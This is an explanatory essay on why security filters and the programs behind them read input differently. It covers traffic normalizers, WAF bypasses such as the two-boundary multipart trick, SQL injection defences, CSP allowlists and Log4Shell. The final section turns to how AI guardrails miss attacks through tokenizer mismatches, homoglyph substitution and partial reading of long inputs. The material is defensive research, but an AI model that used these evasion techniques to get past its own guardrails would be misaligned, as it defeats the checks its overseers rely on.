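The server may keep either copy of each letter, and some copies may never arrive, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible words. The IDS could follow all of them at once, which Handley and colleagues call bifurcating analysis. This works when the possibilities are few, such as whether a user's Backspace key or Delete key erases a letter. But here the number doubles with each ambiguous letter, so a longer message would soon exhaust the IDS's memory.

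They considered two other solutions. An intrusion detection system (IDS) on every server could inspect exactly what that server received, but the site could no longer watch everything from a few places. Alternatively, the IDS could keep a database of every machine on the network, but it would need a model of every version of every operating system and application. Raising an alarm at every strange packet would not work well either, because harmless traffic contains many of them, even inconsistent repeats like those in the example.

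They proposed a traffic normalizer, a device that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites it before the IDS or the server receives it. For "root" and "nice", it could keep the first copy of each letter that arrived and replace any later one. In their example, both the IDS and the server would then read "noct", so the IDS would not need to know which copy the server would use.

#### Speed and side effects

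Handley and colleagues listed 73 possible normalizations and implemented 54 of them in a program called norm. They tested it on a PC that cost less than $1,000, using 100,000 packets recorded from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's internet connection. With all its checks on, norm processed about 101,000 packets, or 397 megabits, a second. In this test, norm only read packets from memory and wrote them back, without sending or receiving anything over a network. Using this result and published figures for a Linux router, they estimated that a version built into the operating system could handle a 100-megabit connection in both directions.

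An attacker could slow the normalizer, norm, by sending it fragmented packets out of order. When the researchers broke the recorded packets into tiny fragments and shuffled them, norm's speed fell to about 90 megabits a second with little shuffling and 41 megabits with a lot. Because the normalizer is in the path, it can drop traffic that it has no room to process instead of letting it through unchecked, as an overloaded IDS does. But an attacker might overload it so that it drops legitimate connections.

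The normalizer may also change what harmless traffic means. One way to stop the TTL trick is to raise every low TTL high enough to reach the server. This breaks traceroute, which engineers use to find the route between two computers by sending packets with low TTLs and recording where each one expires. Another normalization removes an option that computers use to agree on sending more data at a time, which slows long-distance, high-speed connections. In terms of the earlier conditions for canonicalization, the normalizer gives up some fidelity so that everyone reads the same thing. Handley and colleagues left the choice of normalizations to each site, but warned that people often underrate the long-term value of preserving the original meaning.

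They also preferred to normalize anything they knew how to normalize correctly, even if they could not think of an attack that used it. They reasoned that designers can miss attacks that rely on such subtle ambiguities, and that removing an ambiguity stops those attacks too. They tested norm by running its output through it again and checking that nothing changed, the same stability test Spotify later used on usernames.

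One ambiguity remained. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, lets a sender mark a position in the data as urgent. If the sender writes "robot" and marks the "b", the receiving application may read "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. Both readings are correct, so a normalizer could not remove the ambiguity without information about the application. Handley and colleagues expected that information to be unavailable, so they worked only on the lower layers of the network, which deliver data without interpreting it.

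### Leaving the attack text alone

A WAF works on the application layer, which Handley and colleagues left out. Like a normalizer, it sits in the path of the traffic, so any request it forwards will go on to the application. But it lacks information about how the application will parse the request.

Older tricks for getting past a WAF disguise the attack text, for example with the double encoding that worked on IIS. Akhavani and colleagues left the attack text unchanged and altered only the structure around it. They first confirmed that all five WAFs in their study blocked the plain text of their attacks, so whenever an altered request got through, the WAF had failed to find the text or to read it as part of the request.

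The researchers focused on three common formats for the body of a request. Multipart, which web forms use to upload files, divides the body into parts. JSON and XML are general formats that programs often use to exchange structured data. Each of the three has a published grammar, a set of rules for what counts as valid. The researchers' program, a modified version of a testing tool called T-Reqs, used these grammars to write valid requests, then made small changes to everything except the attack text, such as damaging headers, removing line breaks and adding stray characters. Over several hours it sent 373,670 requests through the WAFs.

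The researchers placed small test applications, built with popular web frameworks such as Flask, Laravel and Spring Boot, behind each WAF. A framework is ready-made code for building websites, and it usually includes the parser that the site will use. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the WAF let the request through and the framework parsed it with the attack text intact. They explained that WAFs usually let malformed requests through because they cannot parse them. If getting past the WAF had been enough, more than half of the altered requests might have counted as successful, although many would have failed at the application.

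The researchers removed any change that a bypass did not need to succeed, which left 1,207 unique bypasses: 351 in multipart, 299 in XML and 557 in JSON. These numbers do not give a success rate, because the researchers discarded redundant requests before counting. Some of the bypasses also use the same idea, because the researchers counted them for combinations of WAF and framework, and two that differed only in a stray character could count separately. The researchers sorted the bypasses into 24 classes, 12 of them for multipart.

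The abstract reports 1,207 bypasses across five WAFs, but the detailed results include none for Amazon's AWS WAF, only for Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity. Every framework was vulnerable when paired with at least one WAF. Akhavani and colleagues take the AWS result as support for their view that strict parsing is enough to prevent these attacks. But they tested the WAFs from the outside, so they could not see whether strict parsing was why AWS did better.

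#### A form with two boundaries

In the researchers' main example, a filter and the program behind it can read the same multipart request differently, though both readings look correct. A line called the boundary separates the parts of a multipart request. The sender chooses the boundary and announces it in a header at the start of the request. An old internet standard also allows the sender to break a long header value into numbered pieces, which the receiver joins together.

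The attacker declares one boundary in the ordinary way and a second boundary in pieces. The WAF uses the first and ignores the pieces, so it finds a part with a harmless value, followed by the end of the form. The framework supports the old standard, so it joins the pieces and uses the second boundary. The real form then starts further down, in a part that contains the attacker's script.

This combines what Ptacek and Newsham call insertion and evasion. The WAF accepts a harmless part that the application ignores, and it misses the part that the application reads. Adding more attack signatures would not help, because the existing rules would already match the script if the WAF applied them to it as part of the form.

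Few senders have a reason to split a boundary into pieces, so the WAF parser's developers may never have encountered this feature. The framework's developers may have supported it only because a standard required it. Both programs can handle normal requests for years without anyone noticing the difference.

#### How many sites this affects

Most websites send simple forms in a plainer encoding than multipart, the one also used in web addresses, with names and values joined by `=` and `&`. An attack that depends on multipart would matter less if these sites refused multipart requests.

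Akhavani and colleagues tested whether websites that receive a form in the plain encoding also accept it as multipart. They used a search engine for website source code to collect 100 "forgotten password" pages from sites ranked roughly between 3,000th and 50,000th in popularity. They excluded about half of the sites, for reasons such as a CAPTCHA or a page that was not in English. On the rest, they submitted the form with an email address that did not exist, changed the request from the plain encoding to multipart, and compared the responses. More than 90% of these sites accepted both encodings.

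That percentage therefore comes from at most about 50 sites, and only from one kind of page, without a CAPTCHA. The researchers sent no attacks, so they did not test whether a bypass would have worked on any of the sites. Still, the cause is probably widespread. If a framework parses several formats by default, so does every site built with it, unless the programmer turns off the extra formats. An attacker can then choose a format that the site's own pages never use.

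Akhavani and colleagues reported the bypasses to the affected companies and projects. Google paid a reward and classified the problem as "Insecure by Default". Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and ModSecurity acknowledged the bypasses. Microsoft also acknowledged them, but said it was already replacing the tested rule set with a newer one that dealt with them.

### A parser that rebuilds the request

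The WAF could try to copy the parser of the application behind it, but a company that sells a WAF to thousands of sites would need to know each site's framework, version and extra parsers. Handley and colleagues thought a similar database impractical for network intrusion detection in 2001.

Akhavani and colleagues' remedy, HTTP-Normalizer, does not need this knowledge. It sits in front of the WAF and parses each multipart request strictly according to the published grammar. It rejects any request that breaks the grammar or uses an obsolete feature that affects the request's meaning. Otherwise, it stores the essential contents in a data structure and writes a new request from that structure. The structure has no place for obsolete or optional features, so the new request cannot contain them. HTTP-Normalizer forwards this new request, whereas an ordinary filter checks the sender's bytes and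 then forwards them.

A normalizer gives the WAF and the application the same simple request to parse. They could still interpret it differently, but it would be an ordinary, well-formed message of the kind both parsers routinely process. The normalizer also puts spacing, capitalization and line endings into a standard form.

The researchers tested it on 63 bypasses covering all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, and Cloudflare's WAF then blocked all eight. The attack text was undisguised, so the existing rules could find it once the structure around it was clear.

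HTTP-Normalizer covers only multipart, while XML and JSON account for 856 of the 1,207 bypasses, about 70%. The researchers expect the same approach to work for those formats but have not built it. To check for false alarms, they used valid examples from the test suites of three software projects. HTTP-Normalizer rejected none, but such examples are written to be well formed. An old phone app or a badly written script may send slightly invalid requests that a site has accepted for years, and only a trial on real traffic could show how many of these a strict parser would reject. The researchers also describe the program as a demonstration, and they did not measure how much it would slow a busy site.

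### How much of a request a WAF reads

Two programs may also disagree about a request because one of them stops reading sooner. A WAF has to hold a request's body in memory to inspect it, and a service that handles very many requests at once cannot give each of them unlimited space, so it sets a limit. If the application accepts longer requests than the WAF inspects, anything after the limit reaches the application unchecked. In Ptacek and Newsham's terms this is evasion, and it does not require confusing a parser. Akhavani and colleagues mention an earlier flaw of this type in Google Cloud Armor, which attackers could exploit with oversized requests. An AI guardrail that judges only the beginning of a long prompt would have the same gap.

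Cloudflare had to change its limit quickly in December 2025, the same week developers disclosed a flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in, and the React team gave it the highest possible severity score, 10.0, according to TechInformed. Cloudflare wanted its WAF to block attacks on customers who had not yet repaired their sites.

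At the time, Cloudflare's WAF held up to 128 kilobytes of a request's body for analysis, while Next.js, a framework built on React, accepts one megabyte by default. Cloudflare (2025) reported that it began raising its limit to one megabyte to protect as many customers as possible.

Sites went offline because of a change engineers made while gradually introducing the larger limit, not because of the limit itself. They noticed that an internal tool for testing WAF rules could not handle the new limit. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off using a system that changes settings on all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. This disabled a rule that tells the WAF to run another set of rules. The engineers had disabled other rules this way many times, but never one of this type. The WAF correctly skipped the rule, then failed when it looked for results that did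 not exist. This kind of error had been possible for years, but no one had noticed.

From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC on 5 December, the affected sites returned only error messages. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic, and all of them used an older version of its software with its standard WAF rules. A newer version, written in Rust, did not have the fault.

An attempt to close a gap of about 900 kilobytes led, through a series of sensible decisions, to a 25-minute outage. One accident is hard to generalize from, particularly since the fault was an old bug in the code that processes WAF rules, and switching off the testing tool only triggered it. But the accident illustrates a drawback of closing parser differentials from outside the application. To match a new detail of the applications behind its WAF, a vendor must change software that serves all its customers, often during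 an active attack.

Cloudflare responded by promising to introduce this kind of setting gradually and to "fail open" on certain errors. If a configuration file is damaged, for example, the system will return to an earlier good state or let traffic through without a score. Ptacek and Newsham preferred firewalls that fail closed, because an attacker who can crash a fail-open gate can then get past it. But attackers do not normally control Cloudflare's configuration files, and for many sites a few minutes without a WAF do less harm than a few minutes offline. Cloudflare expects to let customers choose between the two for some services, since a bank and a recipe site might reasonably choose differently.

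### Should parsers be strict?

Many parser differentials exist because programmers made their parsers tolerant on purpose. An early specification of the Internet Protocol advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept, which became known as the robustness principle. The specification acknowledged that people might interpret the protocol differently, and tolerance let their programs communicate while the details were still unsettled.

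Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that programs do harm in the long run when they quietly accept faulty messages or guess what the sender meant, though they still want programs to survive bugs and attacks. Their document, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, is advice from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet standards.

Thomson and Schinazi argue that if one program sends a slightly faulty message and the others accept it, nobody has a reason to fix the fault. Over time it spreads, and anyone who writes a new program has to accept it too. They give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Some widely used servers broke off the connection if a browser's opening message ended with an empty field. The rules allowed such a field, but browser makers had to learn about the bug and arrange their messages to avoid it, as if the protocol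 required it.

From such cases, Thomson and Schinazi conclude that a protocol tends to settle into one of two stable states. If most programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once, and its author fixes it. If most are tolerant, faulty programs work, and every new program has to tolerate the same faults. They worry mainly about programs that can no longer communicate, but the tolerant state is also bad for filters, because each application tolerates its own set of faults and a WAF has to know all of them to read requests as the applications do.

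Strict rules can also fail. BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other where to send traffic, once required a network to end its session with a neighbour after receiving a certain kind of invalid message. Thomson and Schinazi report that many operators used milder responses instead, and a later standard replaced the rule with more tolerant but precise instructions for each type of error. Uniform tolerance of this kind would help a filter almost as much as strictness, because a WAF can read a faulty request correctly if the standard defines exactly what every program should do with the fault.

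Thomson and Schinazi also limit their advice to software that people can update. A factory machine or an old medical device may send the same faulty messages for 20 years. Rejecting those messages does not get the equipment repaired, so its owner has to accept them or replace it.

#### The argument from language theory

The LangSec (language-theoretic security) researchers make a stronger case for strictness. On their website, they blame the internet's insecurity on improvised code for handling input. They want programmers to treat the set of valid inputs as a formal language, define it with a grammar, and check the whole input against that grammar before acting on any of it. HTTP-Normalizer follows this approach, and the two are connected through Sergey Bratus, a leading member of LangSec and one of Akhavani's co-authors.

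LangSec researchers also argue that some formats cannot be fixed. In *The Science of Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2011) trace a "huge share" of insecurity to formats that programs can process safely only by solving problems proved unsolvable. Computer scientists classify languages by how hard it is to recognise their valid sentences. For regular languages, the simplest class, an algorithm can always determine whether two grammars accept the same inputs. For context-free languages, which are more expressive and can describe brackets nested to any depth, no algorithm can do this for every pair of grammars. For the most complex formats, no algorithm can determine for every input whether it is valid.

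If nobody can prove that the filter and the program behind it accept the same language, testing may find differences but can never show that none remain. A format's designers can avoid this problem by keeping the format simple. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) presents an attack method called the "parse tree differential attack", a systematic search for inputs that two parsers break up differently. Akhavani and colleagues' search has much the same aim, although they compared the WAF's decision with the framework's output.

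The unsolvable problems probably explain only a few of the bypasses in that search. JSON has a short, precise grammar that programs can check efficiently, but it produced more bypasses than multipart or XML. In many of these, the framework accepted JSON with stray characters where the grammar allows none. The programmers of the filter, the framework or both could have enforced the grammar but had not. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, another LangSec paper, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, attributes parser differentials to avoidable weaknesses in how people develop software, which fits the JSON cases better.

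Some parties can avoid these differences more easily than others. The developers of a framework can make its parser strict, and every site that installs the new version will benefit, though some will find that an old client no longer works. A WAF vendor cannot change the framework. It can only refuse requests that the application would have accepted, and customers will blame the vendor when a legitimate request fails. Akhavani and colleagues recognise this pressure and say they do not blame vendors for it. The owner of a single site has more freedom, because they can first run a strict parser in a mode that records what it would reject without blocking anything. After a few weeks, the owner will know whether any real customers send requests that break the rules.

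## Why did web security move to allowlists and parameterized queries, and did it work?

Strict parsing lets a filter and an application read a request the same way, but it does not show whether the text in a form field will do harm once the application pastes it into a database command. Web developers therefore began building commands with parameterized queries, which fix a command's structure before the user's text arrives. They also adopted allowlists, which accept only specified inputs. Parameterized queries stop SQL injection wherever programmers use them properly, though programmers still release software without them. Allowlists suit simple form fields, but they worked poorly for controlling which scripts a web page may run.

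### What goes wrong with O'Brien

Suppose a shop's staff search for a customer by surname, and the program pastes the surname between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The apostrophe ends the surname early, as it did in the search for men's shoes, and the database reports an error.

Many programmers tried to repair the text before pasting it. A program can refuse apostrophes, but then it also rejects names like O'Brien. It can instead double them, which is called escaping. SQL treats two apostrophes in a row inside quotation marks as one ordinary apostrophe, so `'O''Brien'` works. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) explains why neither repair is enough.

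Numbers in SQL have no quotation marks around them, so an attacker can add SQL after a number without typing an apostrophe. If a shop's program looks up shoes with `WHERE size = 10`, a visitor can change the `10` in the web address to `10 OR size = 11` and get both sizes. Su and Wassermann describe a more harmful case, in which an online store looks up a customer's saved credit cards by a numeric card type. The store's program doubles every apostrophe, but an attacker can still get every card number in the database by adding a condition that is always true after the card type.

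Escaping can also fail with text that the application stored earlier. When the database saves `'O''Brien'`, it keeps the name with a single apostrophe. Another part of the program may later fetch the name, trust it because it came from the company's own database, and paste it unescaped into a new command. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this mistake a second-order attack.

### Fixing the structure first

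With a parameterized query, the application sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses this command as a comparison between one column and one value. The application supplies O'Brien separately, and the database puts the name in the empty place without parsing it as SQL, so the apostrophe is an ordinary character. If an attacker submits a complete SQL command as a surname, the database searches for a customer with that surname and finds nobody.

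The application therefore no longer needs to recognize attacks. In the earlier failures, such as the double encoding that fooled IIS or the form with two boundaries, a check approved one reading of the text and the interpreter acted on another. With a parameterized query, the surname goes into a place that can hold only a value, however many times the application decodes it first. David C of the NCSC writes that the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction.

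MySQL, a widely used open-source database, has offered parameterized queries since 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software makers from the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The protection has limits:

- A placeholder can stand only for a value. If customers can sort shoes by price or by name, the program has to write the chosen column into the command itself.
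- Some applications let users supply part of a command on purpose. Su and Wassermann mention Bugzilla, a program for tracking software bugs, which can save the conditions of a search for later use.
- A programmer can still paste user text into the command before sending it to be parsed. Some database drivers also offer a mode that only imitates a parameterized query by pasting in escaped values, which brings back the risks of escaping.
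- The database does not check whether a user is entitled to a value. A customer who changes order number 1041 in a web address to 1042 has supplied a perfectly good number, and the application has to check whose order it is.

### Injection as a change in the parse tree

The shoe search shows what injection does to a command. A database parses a command into a parse tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together. These are the trees for the two versions of the condition:

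```
size = 10              size = 10 OR size = 11

comparison                       OR
 /   |   \                  /          \
size =   10          comparison     comparison
                      /   |   \      /   |   \
                    size  =   10   size  =   11
```

In the tree on the left, the visitor's text is `10`, a single leaf. On the right it is `10 OR size = 11`, which spreads over both sides of the tree. The smallest branch that holds all of it also holds the first `size =`, which the programmer wrote, so no branch consists of exactly the visitor's text.

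Su and Wassermann turned this observation into what they called the first formal definition of such attacks. They call an input a valid syntactic form if the tree has a node with exactly that input beneath it, and if the node is of a kind that the programmer allows. Most programs would allow only numbers and strings, while Bugzilla could allow a whole condition. An application P builds a command q from the inputs i₁ to iₙ, possibly after filtering them. The command is an injection attack if two conditions hold:

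1. q has a valid parse tree, so the database could run it.
2. At least one of the inputs, as it appears in q, is not a valid syntactic form in that tree.

By this definition, the unescaped O'Brien is an error, not an attack, because the command has no valid tree. The definition also explains why a filter cannot judge an input in isolation from the surrounding query. Su and Wassermann point out that `DROP TABLE employee` can be a command or harmless text, depending on what surrounds it. The student's question about `DROP TABLE` on a database forum would pass this test because all of it sits inside one string.

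#### Testing the definition

Su and Wassermann built a tool called SQLCheck that applies their definition. It puts a secret marker before and after each piece of user input, and the markers stay in place while the application assembles its command. SQLCheck then parses the finished command with a modified SQL grammar, in which the text between a pair of markers must form a single permitted node in the parse tree. If the parse fails, SQLCheck blocks the command. Otherwise it removes the markers and passes the command to the database. Su and Wassermann proved that this procedure allows a command if and only if the command is grammatical and not an attack under their definition.

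Su and Wassermann tested SQLCheck on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language, it stopped all 18,424 attack requests and allowed all 3,824 harmless ones, and each check took about three milliseconds. The proof implied a perfect score, so the test mainly showed that the program had no serious bugs. Another research group had compiled the attacks from published exploits, and Su and Wassermann note that the attacks were not written to defeat SQLCheck.

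They also noted that an attacker could forge a marker inside the input by trying every possible string, since each marker was four random letters. The remedy is to look for markers in the input and escape them. A true parameterized query does not have this weakness, because the value is never part of the same string as the command.

SQLCheck is a gate, like a WAF, but it uses much better information. A WAF inspects only the incoming request, whereas SQLCheck can parse the finished command by the rules of SQL and identify which parts of it came from a user.

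The definition therefore requires a grammar, because without rules that assign each text a definite tree, nobody can determine whether an input has changed the tree. Even SQL has dialects, so programmers have to add any construct that their database accepts but SQLCheck's grammar lacks. Su and Wassermann considered building the check into the database's parser, but decided against it because companies move applications between databases and could lose the protection without noticing. Using a separate parser allows the same kind of parser differential that affects WAFs.

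The definition also assumes the programmer's text is correct. A programmer might write `WHERE col` and let the user supply the rest, such as `> 5`. Many SQL grammars have no node for `> 5`, so the definition would count every such command as an attack, including the ones the programmer wanted. Su and Wassermann found no program that built queries this way.

### Allowlists for simple fields

A placeholder can't stand in for a column name, so a programmer who lets customers sort by price or by name can use an allowlist instead. If the customer's choice is on the list of permitted columns, the program writes its own copy of the name into the command. An attacker can choose only among those columns. Similar checks work for a quantity between 1 and 99 or a two-letter country code. In Su and Wassermann's credit card example, accepting only digits would have stopped the attack.

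A blocklist has to cover every attack and every way of encoding it, whereas an allowlist only has to describe the legitimate inputs. This is easy for a shoe size, and the check rejects anything else, including overlong or doubly encoded characters. The program has to make this check on the server, even if a drop-down menu in the browser offers only valid choices, because an attacker can send a request without using the menu.

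Surnames are harder to allowlist. A programmer who accepts only the letters A to Z rejects O'Brien and García. Adding apostrophes, hyphens, spaces and the letters of other alphabets allows more real names, but also more of the characters that attackers use. A comment box has to accept almost anything. Allowlists work best when the designer can describe the legitimate inputs in advance and none of them can do harm later. Designers could list trusted websites in advance, but those lists often included sites that could still do harm.

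### The allowlist for scripts

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a browser feature that limits the damage when an attacker plants a script in a page (cross-site scripting). The website sends a policy with each page, which traditionally lists the servers (hosts) from which the page may load scripts. If an attacker plants a tag in a comment that loads a script from the attacker's own server, the browser refuses to load it because that server is not on the list. The browser also refuses to run inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, because it cannot distinguish the site's scripts from the attacker's.

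*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) tested how well Content Security Policy (CSP) worked. The researchers used a Google search index of about 106 billion pages, some 3.9 billion of which had a policy. Many sites shared the same policy, often because they ran the same shop software, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once. A program then checked the policies for known weaknesses that would let an attacker run a script despite them.

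| Group of policies | Number | An attacker could get past | Listed an unsafe host |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Enforced, and aimed at cross-site scripting | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| Same, without obvious mistakes | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

The figure of almost 95% overstates the failure of allowlists. Of the enforced policies, 87.63% permitted inline scripts without any further condition, which removes the protection no matter which hosts are listed. Weichselbaum and colleagues think many owners did this because banning inline scripts meant rewriting large parts of their sites. The third row is a fairer test because it covers only policies that avoided this mistake and did not permit scripts from everywhere. About 42% of those policies still listed a host through which an attacker could run a script. The true share was probably higher, because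 the program could find only a few kinds of unsafe content automatically.

#### How a trusted host lets an attacker in

The researchers found unsafe content on 14 of the 15 hosts that policies listed most often. Twelve were exploitable outright, and the other two only if the policy also let scripts run text as code. Google owned nine of the 15, all of which had unsafe content.

None of these hosts had to be malicious or broken. One common cause was JSONP, an older technique for fetching data from another site. The page requests a script from an address that includes the name of the function that should receive the data. The host replies with a script that begins with that name. If the host accepts any text as the name, whoever writes the address also writes the beginning of the script. The browser runs the script because it comes from a permitted host.

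AngularJS caused a different problem. This popular library evaluates expressions it finds in a page so that programmers can write templates. An attacker who can plant text in a page can load the library from a permitted host and place an expression beside it. This works even if the attacked site doesn't use AngularJS, as long as a host on its allowlist has a copy. The library works as designed, but it acts as a second interpreter that executes the attacker's text.

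Neither pattern endangers the host that offers it, so the host's owner has no reason to change anything. The owner of the site that allowlists the host cannot change the pattern and may not know it exists.

Browser makers tried to make the lists more precise by letting a policy name a folder or a single file on a host. But CSP's designers relaxed this restriction for redirected requests because of a privacy problem. If any listed host redirects visitors to an address they supply, an attacker can use that redirect to reach files outside the permitted folder. Such redirects are common, for instance in login systems.

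Long lists were less safe than short ones. Half the policies listed at least 12 hosts, and the longest listed 512. Very short lists were still fairly safe, but the researchers could bypass 94.8% of the policies that had 12 hosts. This may be because each added host is another chance to include an unsafe one. If each host independently had a one-in-five chance of offering something unsafe, a list of 12 would include at least one such host with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%.

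#### A secret for each page

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed replacing the list of hosts with a nonce, a random value that the site generates each time it serves a page. The site puts the nonce in the policy and on each of its own script tags, and the browser runs only scripts that carry it. An attacker who plants a script tag in a comment cannot predict the nonce of a page served later, so the browser does not run the planted script.

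The browser then does not have to check where a script comes from or what it does. The site marks its own scripts as it builds the page, much as a programmer writes the fixed part of a parameterized query before the user's data arrives. Trusted scripts often load further scripts, which would lack the nonce, so the researchers proposed an extra keyword, `strict-dynamic`, that extends trust to those further scripts.

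Google had tried both methods on Google Maps Activities, which had about four million users a month. The team began in February 2015 with a policy that included a list of allowed hosts, and had to make five major changes that year as the application and the services it relied on changed. The list grew to 15 long addresses and still included a JSONP service that an attacker could use. After switching to nonces with `strict-dynamic`, the team had made no further changes by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

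That is one application at a company whose engineers had designed the new method. The researchers also expected nonces to stop a large majority of cross-site scripting attacks, but they based this on hundreds of bugs in Google's internal records, which outsiders cannot check. In 2016, fewer than 1% of the policies they collected used nonces to control scripts.

A nonce also protects less completely than a parameterized query. If a programmer pastes a visitor's text into a script that carries the nonce, the browser runs it. If a trusted script uses a visitor's text as the address of another script, `strict-dynamic` lets the browser load that second script, which a list of allowed hosts might have blocked. If a site sends both kinds of policy, the browser requires a script to satisfy both. Weichselbaum and colleagues recommend CSP only as a second defence, in case programmers make a mistake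 in building the page.

### How much SQL injection is left?

David C wrote in December 2025 that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that people now rarely see the flaw in websites. He credits better defaults and methods, which developers adopted after a decade of data leaks. He gives no figures.

In the same week, CWE (2025) ranked SQL injection second among the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, behind cross-site scripting and up from third a year earlier. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a catalogue of types of flaw that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. SQL injection was also the second most frequently reported type of flaw in 2006, with 14% of new reports.

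The two claims rest on different measures. CWE's ranking combines the number of reported flaws of each type with their average severity. The reports are CVE records, public entries that each describe one flaw, usually in a product that many organisations can install. A flaw counts once whether ten sites run the product or ten million. A flaw in a website that a company built for its own use usually gets no CVE record. SQL injection could therefore become rare on the sites most people visit while reports about add-ons and specialised business software keep accumulating.

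CWE reports almost 1,000 more SQL injection records in its 2025 list than in the previous one, but its team warns against reading too much into such changes. The total number of records grew to 39,080, and the publishers of the records now classify 67% of them themselves, up from 53% a year earlier.

CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. When CWE applied the same ranking method to 182 recent entries, SQL injection did not make the top ten. The CWE team suggests that some types of flaw are easier for scanning tools to find, some give attackers more of what they want, and some attacks are harder to notice. This supports David C to a degree, though the catalogue reflects only attacks that somebody detected and reported.

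The flaw at the top of that list was OS command injection, in which a program pastes a user's text into a command for the operating system. The remedy is the same in principle. CISA (2024) wrote that developers have long been able to prevent the flaw by separating the input from the command, yet attackers had recently used it to break into network equipment and run their own code.

#### One flaw in a widely used product

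A few flaws can still do great harm. Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* (2024) reports that CISA and the FBI issued their 2024 alert after attackers exploited SQL injection in MOVEit, a program that companies use to exchange files. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people. Those people's data was in MOVEit because an employer or a supplier used it.

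In their alert, CISA and the FBI call SQL injection a persistent defect in commercial software, 20 years after MySQL introduced parameterized queries. The agencies say that these queries prevent the flaw, that cleaning up input is brittle and hard to enforce across a large program, and that attackers can often bypass it. The difficulty is using parameterized queries everywhere, since a large application may contain thousands of database commands and an attacker needs only one that a programmer built by pasting in user input.

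CISA and the FBI therefore want manufacturers to rely less on programmers' memory. They recommend code libraries that make parameterized queries the easiest way to reach the database, and automatic checks on newly submitted code. They also ask senior executives to order a formal review of existing code. David C's remark about better defaults supports this approach, and better defaults may explain why websites improved faster than other software. Many websites run on a few popular frameworks, so changing a default in one framework affects every new site built with it.

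The evidence suggests that parameterized queries work where programmers use them, and that they have spread slowly and unevenly. No public count shows what share of websites still has the flaw, so David C's "rarely" is plausible but unproven.

### Why WAFs survived

Parameterized queries help only those who can change the code, and companies often can't change the software they depend on. MOVEit customers had to wait for its maker, Progress, which released patches for three critical flaws over about two weeks in 2023. Other companies have old applications whose programmers left long ago, and rewriting every query may take years. A WAF works without access to the code, so it is useful as a second layer against flaws that nobody has found yet.

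A WAF is also useful as a stopgap after someone finds a flaw. Engineers use the term virtual patching for blocking requests that would trigger the flaw until the owner can install the real repair. Cloudflare hurriedly changed its inspection limit in December 2025 as part of such an effort.

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is the best-known case. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write log files. If a log message contained an expression in a special notation, Log4j replaced the expression with a value that it looked up, and one type of lookup could fetch code from another computer and run it. Websites log much of what visitors send, such as search terms and browser names, so an attacker could send an expression in any of these and wait for Log4j to treat the logged data as an instruction.

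Many companies did not know which of their programs contained Log4j, because it came as a component of other products. Finding and updating all the copies took weeks or longer. A WAF vendor could write a rule against the expressions much sooner and apply it to thousands of sites at once.

Attackers soon learned to disguise the expressions. Log4j allowed one expression inside another, so an attacker could split a forbidden keyword into pieces, which Log4j joined after the WAF had checked them. Vendors widened their rules, and attackers found new disguises, as they had with the many spellings of a slash. Some dangerous text also reached logs without passing through a WAF, and some passed through one and did no harm until an internal program logged it.

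The rules were still useful because much of the early attack traffic came from automated scans that sent the same few strings to every address they could find, and a simple rule stops those. A rule mostly just delays an attacker who studies one site and adapts, and how much protection that delay provides is part of a longer dispute over imperfect filters.

Log4j's first patch proved incomplete, and within days its developers released another version that removed the feature that interpreted expressions in log messages. Log4j now writes a visitor's text to the log unchanged, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising an expression there.

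## Which of these failures also affect AI guardrails, and do the web fixes work there?

Some web filter failures also affect AI guardrails in nearly the same form. A guardrail and the model behind it process the same input separately, so they may split the same characters into different units, and the guardrail may read only part of a long input. The web fixes work well for these mismatches. They help less with encoded text, because a language model can decode far more than a web server can, and they do not help when an attack depends on what the text means.

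### How a tokenizer divides text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are character sequences from a fixed list, and replaces each one with a number. The model works on these numbers rather than letters. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelt word becomes several. A guardrail that uses a neural network also has a tokenizer, often different from the language model's, because each model works only with the tokenizer used in its training.

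Some tokenizers canonicalize text before splitting it into tokens, for example by lowercasing it, applying NFKC, or dropping characters missing from their vocabulary. Others preserve every byte. If the guardrail's tokenizer drops an invisible character that the model's tokenizer keeps, the two programs work on different text, which is a parser differential.

A guardrail can also fail when its tokenizer agrees with the model's. If someone replaces the Latin a in a word with the Cyrillic а, the word no longer matches its usual token, and the tokenizer breaks it into fragments. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found this with all three tokenizers they tried, so they attribute the weakness to this way of dividing text and not to any one model. A large model may still recognise the word when a small guardrail does not, because the large model learned from far more text, including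 text with odd spellings. Canonicalization can still help, because it restores the usual word before the guardrail reads it.

### How much of a long input a guardrail reads

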